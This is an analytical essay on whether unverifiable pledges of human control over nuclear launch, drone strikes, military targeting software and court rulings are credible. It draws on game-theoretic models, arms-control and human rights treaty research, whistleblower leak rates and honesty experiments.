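A promise is easy to make if nobody can find out that you broke it. If that were the only factor, pledges of human control would be most common where outsiders can see the least. The table compares the current cases.

| Case | Who can look | What they see | When | How firm the promise is | How readily it was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
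| Nuclear launch | Cleared legislators and inspectors, rivals with spies | Contracts, written procedures, missiles in flight | Often years later, if ever | Policy statements, one of them in American law | Readily, by seven of nine nuclear-armed states |
| Armed drones | Mostly the enemy, who collects the wrecks | Chips, missing receivers, flight behaviour | Weeks or months after an attack | National policies and assurances, no treaty | Assurances readily, a treaty not so far |
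| Targeting software | The military, and suppliers in part | Craters for the public, some queries for suppliers | Months later, through leaks and lawsuits | A commander's promise and contract terms | The promise readily, the contract terms after a bitter dispute |
| Court rulings | Both sides, appeals judges, anyone who reads the docket | Full written reasons, but not drafts or discussions | Days for errors, months for the use of AI | Guidelines and rules for judges and staff | Readily, by courts in several countries |

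Pledges about nuclear launch fit the pattern. Governments make them freely, and outsiders see very little of how launch decisions are made. Courts fit less well, because they publish more than nuclear or drone forces do and still make some of the most demanding promises. Governments that readily give assurances about drones resist a treaty, although outsiders would see the same wreckage under either.

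### A bet on not being caught

A small game shows when secrecy should matter. Suppose a government, army or court can choose whether to make a pledge. The pledge brings it a benefit *b*, such as praise from allies or less criticism at home. Delegating the decision to a machine brings it *g*, which is negative if it would rather keep the decision. If it pledges but delegates anyway, it gets caught with probability *q* and then suffers a penalty *F*.

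| | Keeps the decision human | Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | g |
| Pledge | b | b + g − qF |

A party that plans to delegate anyway needs to consider only the right-hand column, and it pledges when *b* is greater than *qF*. In the following example, *b* is 2, *F* is 20, and three parties differ only in what they gain from delegating.

The first gains a lot (*g* = 5). It gets 5 if it refuses to pledge and only 2 if it pledges and complies, so it never complies. If it pledges and cheats, it gets 7 − 20*q*, which is more than 5 when *q* is below 0.1. When *q* is above 0.1, it refuses to pledge.

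The second gains a little (*g* = 1). Complying gives it 2 and cheating gives it 3 − 20*q*, so it cheats when *q* is below 0.05 and complies when *q* is higher. It pledges in both cases.

The third would lose by delegating (*g* = −1). It pledges and complies at any *q*.

| | q = 0.02 | q = 0.07 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5 | Pledges and cheats | Pledges and cheats | Refuses to pledge |
| g = 1 | Pledges and cheats | Pledges and complies | Pledges and complies |
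| g = −1 | Pledges and complies | Pledges and complies | Pledges and complies |

Being able to cheat unseen therefore makes pledging easier only for the first party, which gains more from delegating than from the pledge. The other two would pledge even if cheating could be seen.

The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. If *F* were 4 instead of 20, the first party would pledge and cheat at any *q* below 0.5. Vague wording can lower *F*, because a government caught with an automated warning centre can argue that "human control" did not prohibit one.

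The game also assumes that outsiders never accuse an honest party. In practice they might, and the party would struggle to prove that its officers really thought about their decisions. A judge could face such an accusation because their natural writing style sets off AI detectors. Let *r* be the chance that a party suffers the full penalty for a breach it did not commit. Complying is then worth 2 − 20*r*, and even the third party would refuse to pledge if *r* were above 0.1. Poor evidence can therefore discourage honest parties from pledging, as well as tempt dishonest ones.

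### Promises that depend on a rival

So far, the pledging party has practiced *unconditional restraint*, keeping a decision human because that suits it whatever others do. A party practicing *conditional restraint* keeps the decision human only if its rivals do the same.

Scharre and Lamberth give historical examples that resemble each. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet without asking for anything in return, after reports that enemy troops would torture and kill soldiers who carried it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 protocol against poison gas would stop binding them if another state broke it.

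Suppose a government with conditional restraint gains 3 if both it and its rival comply, loses 6 if it complies and the rival cheats, and gets 0 without a pledge. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, the expected value of joining is 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 9*p* − 6. The government joins only if it thinks *p* is greater than two-thirds.

Poor observability now works against a pledge. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be any of the three parties in the first game. At *q* = 0.02 all three pledge but only one complies, so joining is worth −3. At *q* = 0.07 two of the three comply and joining is worth exactly nothing. At *q* = 0.2 the worst party refuses to sign, the other two comply, and joining is worth 3. (This is a rough combination, since a real rival would also be wondering what the government meant to do.)

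The timing of detection also matters. If the government noticed 80% of breaches early enough to cut its loss from 6 to 1, its expected loss from a cheating rival would be 2. It would then join if it thought the rival was more than 40% likely to comply. This is why Nitze demanded that verification catch violations early. Early warning is plausible for a missile factory but hardly plausible for a launch decision that takes ten minutes.

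Scharre and Lamberth think that states keep to an agreement more out of fear of retaliation than because of its legal status, so each side must be able to see what the other is doing. They add that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. If they are right, states could hardly sustain an agreement in which each side keeps those limits only as long as the other does.

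People who design verification methods often have this second game in mind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that good methods could help bring about agreements. Its main proposals involve locating AI chips and checking that nobody is using them for very large training runs, so they would do little to verify a promise about one officer's judgment. The general point still holds if governments are holding back because they distrust each other, but it fails if a government wants to delegate decisions to machines, because better verification would give it another reason to refuse.

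### What governments do when few people check

Human rights treaties are a good place to look for the first game, because a government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly threaten other states, so they have little reason to police it. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once Hathaway allowed for other influences, such as war and economic development, ratification often went with a worse record than expected, except in full democracies.

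Hathaway's explanation closely resembles the pledging game. A government that ratifies a treaty declares its position to the world, and may earn credit for that whatever it does afterwards. Where monitoring is weak, it can get the credit and ignore the treaty. It may even use ratification to relieve pressure for real change. Hathaway contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, where information about compliance is easy to get and accepting the rule seems to change behaviour.

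She is careful about cause and effect. Governments with bad records may be keener to ratify, or outsiders may know more about abuses in countries that have ratified. The second possibility would make cheating harder to measure, because closely watched governments would look worse than equally abusive ones that are watched less.

Some treaties have optional parts that let individuals or other states complain to a UN committee about a government that accepts them. She finds that non-compliance appears less pronounced among governments that accept these parts. They may behave better because they expect complaints, or governments that plan to cheat may decline the extra scrutiny. In the game, a higher *q* has both effects.

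Hathaway's later article, *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (2007), shifted the emphasis to enforcement at home. She predicted that a poor human rights record would deter democracies from ratifying, because their courts and legislatures might force them to comply, but would not deter governments that face no such constraint. A democracy with a torture problem thus resembles the first party at *q* = 0.2, and a dictatorship with the same problem resembles that party at *q* = 0.02. This is encouraging for pledges about human decisions in countries where lawsuits can force disclosure, as Anthropic's lawsuit did.

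Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, is more positive about treaties. She accepts that governments sometimes ratify in the hope of escaping pressure, but argues that this is not typical and that ratification improves practice on average, because people inside the country use the treaty to demand their rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, report growing evidence that human rights treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies and where civil society is strong, and warn that they may be failing with the worst abusers. Both findings can be true, because practice can improve on average without improving in the worst dictatorships.

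An important limit of this comparison is that a torture victim knows what happened and may survive to describe it, while people hit by a missile don't know whether an officer read the file first. There may therefore be no one to fill the role that Simmons gives to citizens.

The opposite mistake is to see governments keeping a promise and conclude that the promise restrained them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answer scholars who had noticed that states usually obey treaties even when nobody enforces them. They compare the scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done harm. She finds about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district as in a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have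 switched to easier music.

States can choose easier treaties in the same way. Downs and his co-authors call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have without it, and argue that deeper treaties need more enforcement. In their illustrative model of two countries with 100% tariffs, a 5% tariff cut holds if each side would punish a violation for two periods. Even a threat to punish forever supports a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

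They find that the first American-Soviet arms agreements were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II cut launchers but left room for total warheads to grow by 50% to 70%. Both sides could honour these limits without giving up much that they had planned.

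A pledge that only the president will order a nuclear launch is shallow in this sense if no president wants to hand the order to a machine. Such a pledge could still be sincere, but decades of perfect compliance would show almost nothing about whether it had restrained anyone.

### Counting treaties without oversight

If states found it easier to make pledges when cheating would go unseen, one might expect many arms agreements that nobody checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their provisions for oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the next level, states report on themselves, and at the one below that, they can only consult each other about concerns. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements (roughly 50), has no oversight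 at all.

The count comes from a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, so its categories are probably preliminary. One heading in the article also describes the 40% of agreements as 40% of regulated weapons, which the count does not measure.

Even taken at face value, the figure doesn't show that states prefer promises they can break unseen. An agreement may lack oversight because outsiders can see breaches without it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no procedure for inspecting satellites before launch. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), American officials had decided that they could use their own intelligence to tell a Soviet weapon from a harmless satellite. A shallow agreement may also lack oversight because nobody expects anyone to break it. The Uppsala figures can't be used to test the claim because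 they don't sort the 50 or so agreements by how visible a breach would have been, or count the proposals that governments rejected.

Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The number fell even though satellites and computers kept improving and cheating did not suddenly become harder to see after 1999. Wan and colleagues blame the loss of trust between the major powers, which is plausible but hard to separate from everything else that changed.

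They also describe a treaty that fits the pledging game fairly well. In 2007 a group of states frustrated with the consensus rule in Geneva began separate talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The talks allowed voting and had a deadline, and 111 states signed the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China did not. Unexploded bomblets are easy to find after an attack, so a state that wanted to keep using these weapons could not expect to sign and then cheat without being noticed. It did better to stay out, as the first party does when *q* is high. Wan and colleagues recommend a similar process for autonomous weapons, but admit that it would not immediately bind the largest military powers.

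### When an inspection reveals too much

Governments that distrust each other could in principle solve the problem by allowing inspections, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because an inspection reveals more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who walks round a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns where the guards stand.

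In their model, one state could arm in secret and another could respond. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition for deterring secret cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the cheat stands to lose. *W* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.2, *S* is 10, *W* is 40 and *k* is 1, the right side is 7, so τ must be at least 0.625.

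That is the minimum for transparency, but security also sets a maximum. If inspections good enough to raise τ above 0.5 also showed the inspecting state how to win a war, it might prefer to attack. The inspected state would then refuse inspections that thorough, so no level of access would satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Their conclusion differs from that of the first game, in which better detection drives a party away, because they study bargains in which the state that gives up arming gets something valuable in return. A government that publicly pledges human control may get only a little praise, so it has less to lose by refusing.

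The case of Iraq should make outsiders cautious about treating secrecy as evidence of guilt. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office. Its weapons programmes had stopped by 1996, but it had another reason to keep inspectors out, because the office also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A nuclear-armed state that refuses to describe its warning system may likewise be hiding a breach of its pledge, or only a weakness that an enemy could use.

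The naval treaties between the world wars involved both games. Coe and Vaynman argue that the great powers could limit battleships because spies and newspapers would notice one under construction, but limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections that Britain refused. One British minister worried that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard". Downs and his co-authors are more critical of compliance. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and according to one historian the United States missed most of Japan's violations. The two accounts are compatible. Governments signed because they expected to notice an extra battleship, and several then cheated on tonnage, which was much harder to see.

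Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. In talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed less access and used a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Gubrud and Altmann's sealed recordings of drone attacks likewise disclose little until the footage has lost its military value.

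Nuclear command is a harder case than a missile factory, where the secrets are only near what an inspector wants to see. An inspector in a warning centre would want to see how a government recognizes an attack and how quickly it can respond, which are the secrets themselves. A third party might inspect on everyone's behalf, as Coe and Vaynman suggest for arms control generally, but each government would have to trust it completely.

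Vaynman and Volpe try to predict which technologies have this problem. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look closely if the uses look alike, and doing so exposes many other things if the technology is also widespread. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and put modern drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology and spacecraft in it. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

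They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. This is an informed extrapolation from their 24 technologies, which are all weapons or vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out components and support systems, so targeting software would probably not have qualified. Still, few if any technologies seem to fit their description better than AI.

For such technologies, they suggest regulating behaviour rather than capabilities, and they accept that other states can respond only after the damage is done. That could work for a rule about how close an unmanned ship may come to a crewed one, but it would not help much with a promise that a human decides, because the outward behaviour may be the same whether or not one does.

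### Which game each domain resembles

**Nuclear launch** fits the first game and unconditional restraint equally well. It fits the first game because governments promise freely, outsiders can hardly check, and the states with the weapons would not support resolution 80/23, which asked for details. It fits unconditional restraint because leaders have little wish to give up the most important decision they could ever make. If *g* is negative, they would make the same promise even if outsiders could check. The published pledges also lack an escape clause like the ones attached to the gas protocol, which suggests that these governments were not relying on their rivals to comply.

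The scope of the promises is a weak test of whether secrecy makes pledges easier to make. If secrecy alone determined what states promise, China could safely have promised to keep humans involved at every stage, as the United States, Britain and France did in 2022. It promised this only for the decision to use the weapons, which is probably the step governments least want to automate, whereas automation could certainly help warning staff. Perhaps China takes its promises seriously enough to avoid making one it may not keep. Or perhaps it fears that engineers would reveal a broken promise, though they have more reason to keep quiet in China than in most places.

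**Autonomous weapons** look more like a case of conditional restraint. If Russia's V2U drones can find targets without an operator, a country that renounced such drones could lose battles to one that did not, especially where jamming cuts the link to human pilots. That helps explain why the Geneva talks have produced no binding limits. But a government that wants these weapons regardless of what its rivals do would also refuse limits. One could distinguish the two motives by offering credible verification and seeing which governments changed their minds. Nobody has been able to make that offer, because the sealed recorders are still a proposal.

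The United States gives assurances that humans make the decisions but resists a treaty that would require this, apparently because a treaty would bind it more. Admiral Cooper's promise covered one war and his successor could drop it, while a treaty would cover future wars and give other governments grounds to complain.

The evidence from **targeting software** fits the claim least well. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out lethal autonomous warfare but could not see how the military used its model, so the Pentagon had little reason to fear being caught. The Pentagon also had a strong reason to agree, because it was already using the model. The first game predicts that it would sign and then use the model as it liked, but it gave up the model instead.

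The game leaves out the drawback of being bound at all, which the Pentagon evidently cared about. Accepting one company's limits would have encouraged others to ask for their own, and officials also feared that Anthropic might interfere with later versions of its software. If *c* is the size of this drawback, a party that means to delegate pledges only if *b* − *c* is greater than *qF*, so if *c* exceeds *b* it refuses even when nobody could ever catch it. RSIS suggested that a similar reluctance to be bound lay behind the votes against resolution 80/23.

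Courts promise human judgment even though they publish their reasons and let the losing side look for mistakes. This counts against the claim, but less than it appears to, because the public sees the ruling while the promise concerns the reasoning behind it. The risk of discovery is high for a judge who delegates carelessly and low for one who does it carefully, so courts do not have a single value of *q*.

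Courts also have their own reasons to pledge. They have no rival that gains by automating first, and judges who announced that software decided their cases would have trouble explaining why anyone should obey them. *g* may well be negative for a court as an institution, but it is probably positive for a tired clerk with forty motions to draft. The game assumes that the same party pledges and delegates, but in Judge Neals's chambers the judge made the rule and an intern broke it. Militaries have the same problem when an admiral promises that humans will decide and a lieutenant approves the target list.

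### Why three domains are too few

Nuclear launch, weapons targeting and court rulings differ in how much outsiders can see, but also in nearly everything else that matters in the two games. The stakes range from one lawsuit to the survival of a country. Drone makers are more tempted to delegate than presidents are, armies have rivals while courts do not, and a higher court can punish a judge in ways that nobody can punish a nuclear power. With three domains and at least four differences between them, several explanations fit equally well. Nuclear pledges may be common because nobody can check them, because leaders would keep the decision anyway, or because so few governments need to make one.

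Adding the three older pledges from the Cold War and its aftermath doesn't help answer this question, since they are in the comparison because nobody could check them. Pledges that are all hard to check can't show whether governments would have made fewer if checking had been easier. Researchers also see the pledges that governments made far more often than those officials considered and dropped.

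A better comparison would keep the parties and the subject the same while observability changed, but even then the explanation can be disputed. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, then agreed on one in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies. According to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she also argues that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible, so the comparison would have to rule that out too.

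European courts may soon offer a cleaner test. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require courts to keep logs of some AI systems. The judges, their workload and the kinds of case will be much the same just before and after that date, but cheating will be more likely to leave evidence. If courts soften their promises of human judgment around then, that would be good evidence that secrecy had made the promises easier to make. If they keep the wording, the more likely explanation is that they meant it or did not expect anyone to read the logs.

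## How much an uncheckable pledge is worth

A pledge that nobody can check could still be worth something in two ways. Outsiders might learn something from the fact that a government, army or court made it, and making it might change how the institution behaves. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a government can be restrained by a sincere pledge even if its rivals don't believe it, or it can reassure a rival with a pledge that doesn't affect what it does.

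### What outsiders learn from the promise

Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a state keeps humans in charge of its nuclear decisions. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) Imagine 100 such states, of which 70 keep humans in charge of these decisions and 30 secretly delegate them to machines. If all 100 would make the pledge, hearing it gives the observer no reason to change that estimate.

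Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows why:

confidence after the pledge = 0.7*a* / (0.7*a* + 0.3*c*)

Here *a* is the chance that an honest state pledges and *c* is the chance that a cheating state does. If the two are equal, they cancel out and the answer is 0.7 again.

Suppose the pledge comes with inspections, and 60% of the would-be cheats decline to pledge, like the party with the most to gain in the pledging game. That leaves 70 honest states and 12 cheats, so the observer's confidence rises to 70/82, or about 85%. If fear of inspectors also made half of those 12 give up delegating, the observer's confidence would rise to about 93%.

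Inspections would also deter some honest states, because they have other secrets to protect. If a fifth of the honest states declined, confidence in those that pledged would still be about 82%. But the 32 states that declined would include 14 honest ones, so an observer who took every refusal as a sign of dishonesty would be wrong almost half the time.

Human rights treaties are a real case in which *a* and *c* seem close. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer's *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* tries to explain why governments with very bad records sign and ratify these treaties at similar rates to governments with good ones. Ratification alone is therefore weak evidence of how a government treats prisoners.

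Nuclear pledges are probably similar, since nearly every nuclear-armed state has made one. A pledge's wording may be better evidence than its existence, because a government planning to automate its warning centre would have some reason to avoid the broad promise of 2022.

### Years without a leak

Years without an exposure can give an observer evidence that the pledge itself does not provide. Suppose insiders have a 5% chance each year of exposing a state that cheats. Over 15 years, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Only about 14 of the 30 imagined cheats would still be undiscovered by then, so if nobody has exposed the state, the observer's confidence should rise from 70% to about 83%.

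| Yearly chance that insiders expose a cheat | Chance of exposure within 15 years | Confidence after 15 quiet years, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 92% |
| 5% | 54% | 83% |
| 1% | 14% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 70% |

If insiders have a 5% chance each year of exposing a cheat, they would expose half of all cheats within about 13½ years, close to the time it took a defector to expose the Soviet biological programme. Under its safeguards standards, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a chance of about 90% of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Insiders would need 45 years to match that.

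The calculation also assumes that a state breaking its pledge has been doing so the whole time. Even at the 5% rate, four years without exposure since the 2022 pledge would raise confidence in it from 70% to only 74%. If a state handed its warning analysis to software last spring, insiders have had hardly any time to expose it, however long ago the state made the pledge.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to estimate the yearly chance. He wanted to know whether thousands of people could really have faked the moon landings. In his model, each person who knows a secret has the same small chance *p* of giving it away each year, by accident or on purpose. If *N* people know it throughout, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

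1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

He estimated *p* from three American secrets that insiders revealed: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and bad forensic science at the FBI. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million. (Grimes later corrected the formula for groups that shrink or grow, but this did not affect the version above.)

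For a secret to have a 5% chance of coming out in a year, about 12,900 people would have to know it at the lowest of these rates, and about 215 at the highest. If 40 people knew that a warning centre had stopped checking its software, the chance of exposure over 15 years would be between 0.25% and 14%. Fifteen years without exposure would therefore raise the observer's confidence to 73% at most.

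Even those rates may be too high. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which he acknowledges could bias his estimates upwards. He tried to compensate by overcounting the people involved, for example by including all 30,000 of the security agency's staff, but nobody knows which error is larger. All three cases also come from a country with a free press. An officer in Russia or China would have fewer places to take the story and probably more to fear.

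*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of notable cases. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing had lasted a median of three years. Taken at face value, that implies a yearly chance of about 21% that the wrongdoing ends, which is more encouraging than the previous cases. But the sample leaves out all the wrongdoing that nobody reported or that continued despite a report, and two of the cases had lasted 26 and 38 years. Most of the organizations also had more than 10,000 employees.

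Violations by small teams are harder to detect through whistleblowers, because fewer people might talk and each has more to fear, since an investigator can more easily work out who did. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) makes this point about companies, where an audit of who had access to a document can reveal the likely source if only a few people did. Baker and colleagues add that a government could choose a small group for a violation, vet its members well and keep them under surveillance.

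This explains some of the disagreement about whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, but they are writing about the development of advanced AI. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, many more people than work in a warning centre or a judge's chambers. They also expect automation to reduce the number of people involved in AI development, and delegation would do the same in a warning centre. If a government replaced 40 analysts with software, there would be 40 fewer witnesses to what happened afterwards, although those analysts would know about the replacement itself.

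### How a promise can bind when nobody is watching

A pledge has no effect inside a government until somebody turns it into orders and budgets. Suppose a minister promises that two analysts will examine the raw sensor data before any warning reaches the president. The ministry has to create and fund the posts, train the analysts, and tell the software supplier to keep the raw data on the screen. After that, the promise is harder to break, because somebody has to cut the posts and change the specification, and colleagues will ask why.

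Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, describe a general version of this argument, in which organizational inertia makes it easier for a state to keep to a treaty unless it has a strong reason not to. But inertia favors whatever is already in place. If the software came before the promise, reluctance to rewrite contracts and retrain staff would keep the software in use. Inertia also does nothing to sustain a promise of "human control" that creates no posts and changes no contracts.

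**Officials who can refuse or report** are a second route. If the president has publicly ruled out automating an officer's job, she can cite that pledge when she objects to a plan to do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and suggests that world leaders declare it a serious offence to take part in a secret, prohibited AI project, even on a superior's orders. The paper says this is not verification in the usual sense, though rivals could see the declaration. A government could make the same declaration about delegating a launch decision, which would at least make it awkward for a superior to order.

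Beri and Baker provide some evidence that people act on such grounds. At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers they studied seemed to have moral reasons, often mixed with others. Half reported first to someone inside the organization, so an official might get a breach corrected without any outsider hearing of it. But between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 90% understood the general nature of the wrongdoing. Analysts who have come to agree with their software a little more each year may not have that understanding. A precise pledge would make a breach easier for them to recognize and therefore to report.

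**Domestic law** makes a promise harder to drop. A new president can let a policy lapse without announcing it, but section 1638 of the US defence act remains until Congress changes it. A government lawyer reviewing a new system can cite it even if no court would enforce it. Congress could also require a named official to sign a statement each year that human analysts still examine the raw data. The official could still lie, but would be personally responsible for a specific false statement.

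### Do people lie when nobody can find out?

An uncheckable pledge can still be worth something if people are reluctant to lie even when they can't be caught, and there is good evidence that many are. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies, covering 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and a higher number earns more money. The experimenter can't tell whether a particular person lied, but too many reported sixes in a large group show that some people did.

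Participants passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. When the top payment was $1, they took home about 62 cents on average. They would have earned about 50 cents by being completely honest and the full dollar by lying as much as possible. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made very little difference.

In further experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues tested explanations for this. The two that fit the results both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. When the experimenters raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. People apparently feel safer reporting a high result when high results are common. If governments behaved the same way, they would pledge falsely more readily once nearly all of them had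 pledged.

States may not behave like people in dice experiments. The researchers deliberately chose experiments without opponents, so honesty couldn't help an enemy, as it could in a war. Participants could gain at most about $50, while a defence minister might consider it a duty to mislead an enemy. A pledge also concerns the future, so it can be broken without anyone having lied. A minister may make it sincerely, and a successor may automate the decision three years later. A spokesperson may then keep repeating the pledge without knowing that anything has changed.

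The experiments apply better to statements by individuals. A judge who signs a line saying "I have read the whole file", or an officer who records that she opened the images before approving a target, is reporting a fact that only she may know, like the person reporting a die roll. Making such statements repeatedly may not make people less honest, since participants who reported many times, in some cases up to 50, lied no more than others. A tired officer with a commander waiting is under more pressure than a student in a laboratory, so the same three-quarters should not be expected. Still, a signed statement about one decision probably does more to make people read the file than a general promise by their institution.

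### Promises that governments and companies made without enforcement

Human rights treaties again provide the largest body of evidence. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui examined 153 states between 1976 and 1999, scoring each on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. After allowing for wealth, democracy, population and past repression, they found that states that had ratified more of the six main treaties tended to have slightly worse records. The link was no longer statistically significant when they also allowed for differences between years, so the safer conclusion is that ratification brought no visible improvement.

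Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international campaigning and civic organizations had better records. They call the combination of findings a "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify for appearances, and doing so helps make the treaties a common standard, which campaigners then use to embarrass them. But the two researchers expected campaigners to help whether or not a particular government had ratified, so their results support the value of a widely accepted standard more than the value of any one government's signature.

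Later work disputes the pessimistic half of this. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that the organizations that monitor abuses have become stricter over the years, so a government that improved could get the same score as before. After correcting for this, he finds that governments that ratify human rights treaties tend to treat their citizens better. This doesn't prove that the treaties caused the better treatment, but it weakens the claim that promises without enforcement are useless.

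Campaigners already use pledges of human control in this way. Kimball bases his proposals for reports and audits on the "human in the loop" principle, which he calls necessary but insufficient. Mexico's resolution at the United Nations cited existing pledges before asking for details. But campaigners for human control lack the victims' testimony that helps campaigners against torture.

The closest study of promises about AI covers companies. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on topics such as safety testing and security, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%,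 and Apple lowest, at 13%.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that kept a promise but published no evidence of it got no credit, even though most of the commitments did not require it to publish any. The scoring was also too generous in places, giving several companies full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produced either.

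The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. This pattern would appear if companies mostly did what suited them anyway, but also if they had all improved their security and sensibly not disclosed it.

### The case against making such pledges

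Critics can reasonably argue that an uncheckable pledge is worse than none because it offers false reassurance. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. Suppose a precaution, such as extra staff to question a rival's warnings in a crisis, costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if the rival has delegated its decisions. If the chance of delegation is 30%, the precaution saves 1.5 on average, which is more than it costs. A government that hears the pledge and lowers its estimate to 10% will expect the precaution to save only 0.5 and will cancel it. If the true chance is still 30%, the pledge has left that government worse off.

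Arguably the mistake was the government's, since under Bayes' rule it had no reason to move from 30%. Rivals may well avoid this mistake, as they seldom took no-first-use promises at face value. The public is easier to reassure, and politicians have an incentive to reassure it, as President Clinton did when he told voters that no missiles were pointed at their children. A government could reduce the danger by describing only what it has done. It can honestly say that it has ordered commanders to keep two analysts on every shift, but not that no machine will ever start a nuclear war.

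A second objection is that these pledges restrain open societies more than closed ones, where insiders are less likely to expose cheating. If insiders have a 10% chance each year of exposing a cheating democracy and a 1% chance of exposing a cheating dictatorship, the chance of exposure over 15 years is 79% for the democracy and 14% for the dictatorship.

How much this matters depends on whether the open state wanted to delegate. If it would keep launch decisions human whatever its rivals did, it gives up very little by pledging. Its openness also makes the pledge more believable, because 15 years with no sign of a violation should raise an observer's confidence to 92% in the democracy but only 73% in the dictatorship. The objection is much stronger for drones, because being more believable would not make up for lost battles. A drone pledge should therefore have an expiry date or an explicit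 right to withdraw.

Finally, a pledge may **reduce the pressure for real checks**. A minister who has promised human control can answer further questions by repeating the promise. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, like Hathaway, think that ratifying a human rights treaty can reduce pressure in the same way. Negotiators also have limited time, and a summit that produces a sentence about human control can look like a success even if nobody discussed inspections.

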